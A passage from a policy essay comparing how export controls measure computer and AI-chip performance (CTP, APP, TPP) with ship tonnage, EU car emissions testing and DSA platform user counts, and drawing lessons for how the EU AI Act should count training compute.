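Officials had to keep raising the limits as well. Until 1998, national security controls applied to computers above 260 MTOPS, and that level then rose to 2,000. In March 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) let companies ship computers of up to 33,000 MTOPS to a middle group of countries without an individual licence, and computers of up to 20,000 to civilian users in a more sensitive group. Seven months later, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) raised the two limits to 45,000 and 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) then introduced a limit of 190,000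 for exports under the same exception. In December 2003, its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also raised the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000, according to the *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

The general level rose about 730-fold in under six years. Computers improved far more slowly than that, so the government must have been relaxing the controls as well as adjusting them for faster machines.

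### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinated their export controls. The members adopted it unanimously, and it took effect in the United States in April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

where R is the peak speed of each processor, in trillions of floating-point operations per second, and W is a weight for its type. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or WT. Only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more count, so a processor that can't perform them scores zero.

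The Bureau based the 0.9 weight on the share of peak speed that vector machines achieved in practice, and called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation of how other machines compared. The first limit was 0.75 WT, which a computer would reach at 2.5 trillion operations per second with ordinary processors, but at only 0.83 trillion with vector processors.

The rule for clusters affected scores much more than these weights did. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an AMD processor that performs 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.00156 WT. A server with four of them scores 0.00624 WT. If a customer joins 256 such servers with Ethernet or another common network, the score stays at 0.00624 WT, because the formula counts only one server. The Cray XT3 supercomputer joined processors of the same speed through a specially designed network, so the formula counts them all, and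 a machine with 1,024 processors scores 1.6 WT, about 256 times as much as the Ethernet cluster with the same number.

Ignoring most of an Ethernet cluster makes sense for export controls, because a foreign buyer could assemble one from parts that were available everywhere. The Bureau chose 0.75 WT partly because China already had clusters among the world's fastest computers. But the formula therefore can't measure how much computation a cluster's owner has available. An AI developer can train a model on servers joined by InfiniBand, one of the networks that the Bureau's guide leaves out of the sum.

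The limit has risen less steeply than it did under CTP. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* reports one increase after the Wassenaar meeting of December 2015. By late 2023 the limit had risen from 29 to 70 WT, and 70 WT is about 93 times the original limit.

APP still applies to whole computers, but it is a poor measure of AI chips. A chip with no 64-bit circuits scores zero, however fast it trains models in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The Bureau therefore added a separate measure for individual chips.

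### Total Processing Performance

The chip controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Under that rule, a chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data quickly with other chips.

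Exporters complained that the rule never defined "operation". AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third, which a manufacturer could count as one operation or two. The choice could halve or double the score. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with Total Processing Performance (TPP):

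TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of these multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 follows the industry's custom of counting each step as two operations, so exporters can usually take 2 × MacTOPS from a data sheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. An exporter has to add up the results for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip supports several formats, use the format with the highest total.

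Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits, both more than three times the limit of 4,800. The two values are nearly equal because the chip's speed doubles when the bit length halves.

The product of speed and bit length varies more between formats on newer chips. Nvidia's GB300 runs six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so its 4-bit score is 50% higher than its 16-bit score. It runs only twice as fast at 6 bits as at 16, so its 6-bit score is 25% lower than its 16-bit score. Only the highest score counts, so Nvidia can't reduce the GB300's TPP by quoting a lower-scoring format. Adding faster 4-bit circuits to a future chip can also raise its TPP, even though some customers may never use them.

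The 2023 rule also closed a gap that Nvidia had used. Nvidia had kept the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3, outside the 2022 rule by giving it slower connections than the H100, although both chips had the same peak speed for AI work. According to the National Law Review, the new rule dropped the test of connection speed and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A chip now falls into the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

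Without the density test, a manufacturer could divide a large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and the buyer could reconnect them. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. A chip a quarter the size of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,956 and the same density, so it would still be controlled. Its TPP would fall below 1,600 only if it were a tenth of the H100's size.

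Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with the new limits in mind. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began, and its density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which the controls would have covered a chip with that TPP. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed, which TPP doesn't measure, matters a great deal when running a trained language model.

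In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security considered measuring the speed of memory and connections, but decided against it because these measures were hard to define or required confidential data. It has since used both. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes some chips eligible for case-by-case licensing to China if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their total memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

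### Sparse operations and chips in one package

The technical notes of the 2023 rule require TPP to be calculated from a chip's peak speed for dense operations, not the higher speed for sparse operations that manufacturers often advertise. This can change how a chip is classified. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speeds as the H100, so its dense TPP is about 15,800, below the 2026 rule's threshold of 21,000. Using the advertised sparse speed would give a TPP of about 31,700, above the threshold.

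The notes are less clear about packages that contain several dies (pieces of silicon). TPP is the total for all processing units "on the integrated circuit", and the notes never mention packages. But density is based on the area of all the "logic dies", so one integrated circuit can evidently contain several dies. On that reading, two joined dies with a TPP of 3,000 each form a single chip with a TPP of 6,000, above the main limit of 4,800.

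The 2026 rule makes this slightly less clear by referring to "other ICs on the same package", which implies that one package can hold several integrated circuits. The phrase may refer only to memory chips, which manufacturers commonly place beside the processor. If it also covered processor dies, a manufacturer could argue that a package with two dies of 15,000 each was two chips below 21,000 rather than one chip of 30,000. The 2026 limit has no density test that might catch such a package. Adding up the dies fits the purpose of the controls better, since a customer uses the package as one processor, but the Bureau could remove the doubt by naming packages in the formula.

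### Rating a machine and adding up its work

TPP gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one, while the European Commission counts them equally when it adds up training compute. Both choices are reasonable because the figures serve different purposes.

TPP measures how much a chip can compute per second, before anyone knows which number format a buyer will use. Weighting operations by bit length gives most chips a similar score in every format, so the rating depends little on how the chip is used. Training compute counts the operations a developer performed in formats it chose. Training in 8-bit formats reduces a model's accuracy very little, so it makes sense to count those operations in full.

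A cluster of H100 chips could perform 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or, in the same time and at the same utilisation, 2 × 10^25 in 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying the number of operations by the bit length gives 1.6 × 10^26 in both cases. A threshold weighted by bit length would therefore mostly measure how long the chips ran, which is useful to a regulator who wants to exempt developers with small budgets.

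Counting all operations equally, regardless of bit length, causes problems when a rule measures a machine's speed. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for computing clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second, without specifying a number format. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^19 at 16 bits, just below the threshold, and 2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, twice the threshold. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the 8-bit figure, but a formula like TPP, which weights operations by bit length, would have avoided the ambiguity.

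The Bureau weighted the speed of a whole machine by bits in its 2022 definition of a supercomputer. According to KPMG, the definition covered systems with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.) The two thresholds are equal when each speed is multiplied by its number of bits.

### Lessons for rules on AI models

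The Bureau's experience suggests that the formula belongs in the rule itself. Its 2022 measure failed within a year because it left one ordinary word undefined. The 2023 version specifies which calculation counts, how many operations it represents and which of the manufacturer's figures to use. APP is similarly precise, and the Bureau added a 32-page guide with calculations for real computers. As a result, Intel can calculate its processors' APP values from its own data sheets and publish them, so customers don't have to work them out. The EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation but leaves the counting methods to guidelines that don't bind the courts.

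A rule also has to state how it treats each number format, including formats that don't exist yet. *Back to Bits* (2025) argues that the growing variety of formats has made plain operation counts unsuitable for comparing computers, and cites the changing corrections in export rules as evidence. Some formats don't have an obvious length. Nvidia's TF32 takes up 32 bits in memory, but the chip multiplies with only 19 of them. The H100's TF32 score is about 15,800 if the length is 32 bits and 9,400 if it is 19. The ambiguity is harmless here because exporters have to use the highest score, and the 16-bit format already gives 15,824.

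CTP, APP and the original version of TPP were only as accurate as the speeds that manufacturers published. Under the 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export and confirm their TPP and memory speed. A regulator can't repeat a training run in the same way, so records matter more for verifying training compute than for verifying chip performance.

Finally, lawmakers should expect to revise both the threshold and the formula, and revision takes more work than changing one number. When the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced CTP with APP, it had to convert every limit in its regulations. For several of them, it found a processor whose CTP matched the old limit and calculated that processor's APP. The limit of 6 MTOPS, which corresponded roughly to Intel's 386 processor of the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. The Bureau corrected four errors in the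 new rule eight days after publishing it and issued two more sets of corrections the next year, *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) and *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007).

During this work, the Bureau found that officials had forgotten one limit for years while raising the main control level several times. A provision on licence applications exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review. This was useful while controls began at 260 MTOPS, but when they began at 2,000, no controlled computer could qualify. Similarly, the European Commission uses a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations as a default limit for companies that modify models. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to decide whether to raise that limit too.

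## How ship size, car emissions and platform users are measured

Like training compute, ship size, car emissions and platform users can each be counted in more than one defensible way. Lawmakers had to decide which parts of a ship to exempt from measurement, and they gave carmakers a lot of choice over how to test emissions. The EU's rules for large online platforms raise the question of who bears the consequences when a company can't separate what counts toward its user total from what doesn't.

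### Ship tonnage and exempt spaces

Tonnage, the usual measure of a ship's size, is based on volume rather than weight. According to the *International Convention on Tonnage Measurement of Ships* from IMO, the UN agency for shipping, tonnage determines crew requirements, safety rules and registration fees, and ports use it to calculate their charges. Shipowners therefore want ships that carry a lot but have a low tonnage.

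Britain's official formula from 1773 used only a ship's length L and breadth B, in feet:

Tonnage = (L − 3B/5) × B × (B/2) / 94

The formula assumed that a ship's depth was half its breadth. A ship 100 feet long and 25 feet wide came to 283 tons whether its hold was 12 or 20 feet deep, so owners ordered deep, narrow ships, which sailed badly. Similarly, a law that counts a model's parameters and ignores its training data treats two models of the same size alike, even if one was trained on much more data.

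From 1854, British surveyors measured a ship's internal volume and counted one register ton for every 100 cubic feet, or 2.83 cubic metres. Many other countries adopted the system. Gross register tonnage covered the whole ship except for exempt spaces. Net register tonnage, on which ports based most of their charges, also left out spaces that earned no money, such as the engine room and the crew's quarters.

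Builders soon began designing ships around the exemptions. Space below the top deck counted only if it was permanently closed, so they cut a small hatch in the deck, called a tonnage opening, and covered it with loose boards. The space underneath was then legally open and still carried cargo, but the opening made the ship easier to flood. A ship with 20,000 cubic metres of space, 4,000 of them under such a deck, would measure about 7,060 register tons with the deck closed and about 5,650 with the opening, a fifth less.

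Under the British rules, a propeller-driven ship could deduct 32% of its gross tonnage for its engine room if the room took up between 13% and 20% of that tonnage. Below 13%, the deduction was normally 1.75 times the engine room's own tonnage. In a 5,000-ton ship, an engine room of 640 tons therefore gave a deduction of 1,120 tons, while one of 660 tons gave 1,600. To pass 13%, builders made engine rooms bigger than the machinery needed.

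### The 1969 formula

An international convention of 1969 replaced register tonnage for most ships on international voyages. It took effect in 1982 and gave existing ships another 12 years. The *1969 International Convention on Tonnage Measurement of Ships Appendixes* (1969) define gross tonnage (GT) as a coefficient multiplied by V, the total volume of all enclosed spaces in cubic metres. The United States has copied the formula into its own rules, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *46 C.F.R. Subpart B* gives it in full:

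GT = K₁ × V, where K₁ = 0.2 + 0.02 × log₁₀ V

For the ship with 20,000 cubic metres, log₁₀ V is 4.301, so K₁ is 0.286 and the gross tonnage is about 5,720. Cutting a hatch in the deck no longer changes the result. The new tonnage is close to the 5,650 register tons the ship had with its tonnage opening. This is partly a coincidence, but IMO explains that the convention was also meant to keep new tonnages reasonably close to the old ones.

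The convention still excludes some spaces that are open to the sea and weather. However, such a space counts if it has shelves or other fittings for securing cargo, or if it is built so that the opening could be closed. The exclusion therefore depends on how the crew could use the space, and covering a hatch with loose boards would not be enough to qualify. Deciding which spaces are open takes care, and ICS Class' *Module 2E Tonnage* (2022), a training manual for ship surveyors, has about ten pages of diagrams of them.

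Gross tonnage also gives owners a reason to keep crew cabins small, because cabins add to it and containers stacked on an open deck don't. Although the gross tonnage formula is better than earlier ones and ended most arguments about what to measure, owners still design ships to fit just under legal limits. Several major safety rules for cargo ships begin at 500 GT, which corresponds to about 1,880 cubic metres, and many large yachts and small cargo ships measure 499 GT.

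The United States also kept a version of register tonnage for domestic laws written before the convention. Some American cruise ships measure less than 100 tons under that system and several times as much under the convention, because their builders still use tonnage openings and similar devices.

### Exempt computation

The European Commission's exception for public synthetic data resembles a tonnage opening, because a developer can lower its training compute total by publishing a data set, without changing the model. The exception for failed data-generation experiments has a milder version of the same problem. An exception causes less trouble when developers can't qualify for it through an easy change that leaves the model just as capable. The exception for evaluations meets this condition fairly well, since a developer that keeps honest records can't count training as a test.

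The 1969 solution of counting everything inside the hull would be hard to copy for AI training, because a training project has no physical boundary like a hull. A cargo hold belongs to only one ship, but a teacher model may help to train twenty student models. Counting everything that contributed to each student would then include the teacher's training twenty times.

Shipping offers a way to give relief without complicating the measurement. Oil tankers with separate tanks for ballast water pollute less, but the extra tanks increase their enclosed volume and therefore their port charges. In 1993 IMO's assembly recommended that ports leave these tanks out when calculating charges. The ship's certificate still gives the full gross tonnage, with the tonnage of the tanks stated separately. AI providers could likewise report total training compute and list each excluded item beside it. The law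 could then reduce a provider's duties for particular items, and the report would still show how much computation the project took.

Article 10 of the *International Convention On Tonnage Measurement Of Ships* invalidates a tonnage certificate if changes to the ship's construction, capacity or use of spaces would increase its tonnage. The rule applies no matter who ordered the work, and it has no minimum like the one-third criterion for modified AI models. But if a change reduces net tonnage, the owner normally has to wait until the current certificate is twelve months old to get a new one. This stops owners from switching between a high and a low figure as it suits them. A similar delay would make sense for an AI provider whose training total falls because it has published some data or reclassified an experiment.

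The biggest difference between tonnage and training compute is how well an inspector can check them afterwards. A surveyor who doubts a ship's certificate can go aboard and measure the ship. Owners have to mark the cargo spaces that count towards net tonnage with the letters CC, at least 100 millimetres high. A model's files show how many parameters it has but not how much text it was trained on. The files of a model with 0.6 billion parameters are the same size whether it was trained on 1 trillion tokens (about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP) or 36 trillion (about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP). The second total exceeds the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, while the first is far below it. Test scores give only a rough idea of which total is more likely.

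### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The EU has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars since 2009. It uses official values from a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. Until 2017 the test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour, with gentle acceleration.

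According to *From laboratory to road* (2014), the cycle was never meant to measure average fuel consumption, and manufacturers appeared to be taking advantage of leeway in the rules. They could test at the warm end of the allowed temperature range, start with a fully charged battery and declare a value up to 4% below the measured one. They could also choose favourable tyres and a favourable track when measuring the car's resistance to motion, which determined how much resistance the rollers applied in the test.

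Small advantages of this kind multiply. If six choices each lower the result by 4%, the official value is 0.96^6 = 0.78 times the car's emissions under neutral conditions. Emissions under neutral conditions are then 28% above the official value, even though no single choice looks unreasonable. Favourable choices in a compute estimate can build up in the same way.

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, compared official values with road data from two sources. One was Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record the fuel they buy and the distance they travel. The other was the fuel monitors built into about 8 million cars. The table shows how far average road emissions exceeded the official values. WLTP is the test that replaced the old cycle.

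| Type of car | Year of registration | Official test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion and ordinary hybrid | 2001 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 4% |
| Combustion and ordinary hybrid | 2016 | NEDC | Drivers' records | About 37% |
| Combustion and ordinary hybrid | 2021 | WLTP | Fuel monitors | 18% |
| Combustion and ordinary hybrid | 2023 | WLTP | Fuel monitors | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 2021 | WLTP | Fuel monitors | 265% |
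| Plug-in hybrid | 2023 | WLTP | Fuel monitors | 401% |

Much of the reduction in car emissions under the CO2 limits appeared only in laboratory tests. ICCT (2024), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, found that official emissions from combustion and hybrid cars fell by 28 grams per kilometre between 2009 and 2022, from 146 to 118, after conversion to the old test's scale. Emissions on the road fell by only 10 grams per kilometre, from 172 to 162.

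### What the new test changed

The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres and includes higher speeds and harder acceleration than the previous test. It leaves manufacturers less choice over temperature, tyres and the state of the battery. The European Commission's analysis found that the new test had cut the gap between test and real-world emissions by about half, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

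The EU also began collecting evidence that manufacturers can't choose. New cars have had to carry a fuel monitor since 2021. National authorities must also check official values by testing cars already in use, according to a Commission report reproduced by EU Monitor. The European Environment Agency now has usable data on 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024.

Estimates of the remaining gap between official and real-world values vary. Agence Europe reports that the Commission put it at 23.7% for petrol cars registered in 2021 and 18.1% for diesel cars. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of about 18% for both together from a larger set of monitor data, and 11% to 12% from drivers' records for 2021 to 2023. The drivers' records come mostly from private cars, so they leave out many company cars. Even with the same monitor data, the gap for 2023 was 19.2% or 22.9%, depending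 on whether the calculation weighted each car by how common its model was. The size of the gap therefore depends on which cars are counted and how they are weighted, but official values are too low by all of these estimates.

The gap has also started to grow again. Earlier ICCT studies of drivers' records put it at about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from cars with a combustion engine fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by only 1%. Fixing the test conditions helped a lot, but manufacturers have had time to learn how to do well in the new test too.

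Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, can emit far more than their official value because the formula relies on an untested assumption about how much of the driving the battery will cover. The official value averages emissions with a charged and an empty battery, weighted by this assumed share, which is called the "utility factor". Suppose a car emits nothing on battery power and 160 grams per kilometre once the battery is empty. With a utility factor of 85%, its official value is 24 grams per kilometre. If its owner does only 30% of the driving on electricity, the real average is 112 grams.

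Real plug-in hybrids do even worse than that. The campaign group T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that cars registered in 2024 had official emissions of 24 grams and road emissions of 145 grams, only 14% below those of conventional cars. The EU plans to correct the utility factor again in 2027, and carmakers have asked it to cancel the change. The 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed for its example Model H has a similar role to the utility factor, and a provider can likewise replace such an assumption with readings from its chips.

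### A margin for on-road tests

For pollutants other than CO2, the EU added a test on public roads. Since 2017, new models have had to complete a drive with equipment attached to the exhaust that measures nitrogen oxides and particles. The EU set the road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor", partly because portable equipment is less accurate. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The first factor, 2.1, gave a road limit of 168, and a later factor of 1.43 lowered it to 114.

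A manufacturer whose car emits 110 milligrams in the road test therefore knows it has passed. The Commission's 30% margin for training compute doesn't give AI providers the same certainty, because it leaves the threshold unchanged. The Commission could follow the car rules by stating how far a later, better estimate must exceed 10^25 FLOP before the Commission treats the original estimate as a breach.

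A generous margin can also effectively change the law. In 2018 EU judges ruled in favour of Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had argued that the factor of 2.1 raised the legal limit without proper authority. A higher court set the ruling aside in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to sue, so whether the factor was lawful remains an open question. The Commission's AI guidelines are open to the same objection where their counting rules effectively move the 10^25 threshold.

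### What road tests can't offer for AI models

The history of car testing shows the risk of letting companies choose their own estimation methods, as the Commission allows AI providers to do. Under the old cycle, the gap between test and real-world results was only 4% in 2001, which a regulator might have considered good enough, but it grew over the next fifteen years. The 2009 limits gave manufacturers a strong reason to look for favourable test conditions, though the gap had begun to grow before then. AI providers have had a legal reason to prefer low compute estimates only since the thresholds took effect, so a comparison of the two estimation methods based on earlier models may not show how providers will behave now.

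A car is much easier to check than a training run, however. Anyone can buy a car years after its official test and measure it again, and drivers notice if it uses too much fuel. Fuel consumption also gives a car's CO2 emissions almost directly. In the Commission's conversion, each litre of petrol per 100 kilometres corresponds to 22.78 grams of CO2 per kilometre, so a car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres emits about 159 grams per kilometre. Electricity consumption is a much less precise guide to training compute, because the number of operations per kilowatt-hour depends on the chips, how well the developer used them, and the number format.

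A regulator could repeat part of a training run if the developer had saved the model at regular intervals, along with the training data for each interval. Repeating a thousandth of a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10^22 FLOP, or about 7,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. If the result matched the next saved version, the regulator could be fairly confident about the operations in that interval. But it would learn nothing about synthetic data or an earlier stage of training that the developer hadn't disclosed.

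In one respect, training compute is easier to define than car emissions. A car's emissions depend on the driver, the weather and the route, so no single value is correct. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, a Joint Research Centre study of 7.7 million cars, attributes variation in road emissions to technical, behavioural and geographical factors. A finished training run used a fixed number of operations, so there is only one correct total once the law states which ones count.

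### Counting the users of a platform

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million users a month in the EU, about 10% of the population. The Commission has to adjust the figure if the population changes by 5% or more. The user threshold therefore depends on the population, much as some proposed compute thresholds would depend on the largest training run, but companies can't influence the user threshold through what they disclose.

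Anyone who sees information that someone else has posted on the platform is a user in this sense, even if they don't buy or click on anything. Ideally each person counts once, but someone who visits on a phone and a laptop without logging in may be counted twice, and the Act doesn't require platforms to track individuals to prevent this. It allows platforms to leave out automated visitors if they can do so without extra tracking.

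As with training compute, these details affect only a few services. In August 2026, the Commission added three: ChatGPT as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures of 57.2 million users for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox, an online games service. If 4% of Roblox's users were duplicates, it would really have about 44.7 million, just below the threshold. ChatGPT would fall below it only if fewer than 29% of its declared 159.1 million users counted.

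The Act says that the Commission "may" set out a counting method in a delegated act. Euronews (2025) reported in March 2025 that the Commission had not done so, and that user counts could therefore differ between companies. In *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, Brandstätter (2026) reported that the method was still unclear in August 2026. The choice of method most affects smaller services and those that combine a platform with another business.

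### Zalando's 83 million users

Zalando, a fashion retailer based in Berlin, is one of these combined services. It sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its website. Only the second activity makes it a platform under the Act, because the product information for those sales comes from third parties.

More than 83 million people used Zalando's website each month, and the European Commission counted all of them. Zalando argued for about 30 million, which it calculated from the value of the goods that other companies had sold through the site. The General Court sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). Zalando's pages had the same design for every seller. If Zalando and another company sold the same shirt, they shared one product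 page, and customers found out who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen information from other sellers, so the Commission could assume that all of them had.

The share of sales was a poor substitute for this information. A visitor might look at dresses from other sellers and then buy only Zalando's own shoes. That visitor counts under the Act but adds nothing to the other sellers' sales. To fall below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million of its visitors had seen nothing from other sellers.

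Zalando also argued that a threshold without an official counting method was too uncertain to be lawful, but the court disagreed. *Zalando v Commission* (2025), by the law firm A&L Goodbody, explains that the provider is responsible for choosing a reliable method that doesn't underestimate the number of users. Zalando could have left out people who saw only its own products if it had found a reliable way to identify them.

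MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports that Zalando has appealed, arguing in part that the court reversed the burden of proof. This objection has some force, since the Commission has to decide whether a platform exceeds the threshold. But the opposite rule would reward companies for not knowing who sees what on their own websites, and Zalando designed the pages that made its users impossible to separate.

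### Who should bear the burden for AI models

The same reasoning would settle some disputes about training compute. Suppose a provider uses one cluster for training and for evaluations, which don't count toward training compute, and keeps no record of how it divided the time. If the cluster performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations, the provider might claim that 30% of them were for evaluations because 30% of its staff worked on evaluations. That resembles Zalando's use of sales figures. The Commission could reasonably count all the operations unless the provider had direct evidence of how many were for evaluations.

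This presumption is harder to justify when a company modifies another company's model without knowing how much compute was used to train it, and so has to use the Commission's default limit. The company depends on the original provider to share that figure, whereas Zalando lacked information about its own website, which it could have changed.

A rule closer to the Zalando ruling would disadvantage the original provider. For example, the Commission could presume that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP if a large company sells it in the EU and won't disclose its training compute to those who modify it. The provider could rebut the presumption by disclosing the figure. The rule would need an exception for small developers and research groups, which may have kept poor records.

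User counts are also easier to correct than training totals. Platforms must publish a new figure at least every six months, and a platform that stays below the threshold for a whole year leaves the category, so an error in one period need not last. Outsiders can make estimates too, because market research companies measure how many people visit websites and use apps. Training happens once, usually in private, and if the developer keeps no records of the run, the total cannot be counted later.

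### A counting method of the right legal kind

The Commission used such outside estimates to set the fees it charged large platforms for supervising them. The fee depends partly on the number of users, and the Commission didn't trust the platforms' own figures to be comparable, so it calculated all the user numbers itself with data from the companies SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each fee decision.

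TikTok won its challenge to the fee decision in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), delivered a week after the Zalando ruling. The General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data. But it held that the Act required the Commission to set out the details in a delegated act, and that attaching them to individual decisions bypassed the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission argued that a detailed method might need updating every year. The court rejected this argument, partly because the Act provides for delegated acts so that the method can change with technology. It annulled the decision but kept the fee in force for the time being. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission has appealed against this judgment and a similar one for Meta.

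The General Court also held that the number of users must mean the same thing throughout the Act, unless the legislators clearly provided otherwise. The Commission defines training compute more broadly for the 10^25 threshold than for the 10^23 criterion. This difference is probably not open to the same criticism, because the AI Act uses "cumulative" compute only for the higher threshold and does not mention 10^23.

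The legal form of the guidelines is a more serious weakness. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate what providers must document, including training compute and energy consumption, but the Commission has put its counting rules in guidelines instead. The TikTok judgment doesn't make that unlawful, because the guidelines aren't binding and the Act allows a delegated act without requiring one. If the reasoning in the Zalando ruling also applies to the AI Act, a provider couldn't escape the 10^25 threshold by arguing that no binding method exists. But if the Commission fined a provider whose total exceeded the threshold only because of rejected synthetic data, the provider could challenge the guidelines' interpretation. The Act's recital mentions only "synthetic data generation", and the provider could ask a court to read that phrase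 more narrowly. A delegated act would give the Commission a much stronger position in such a case.
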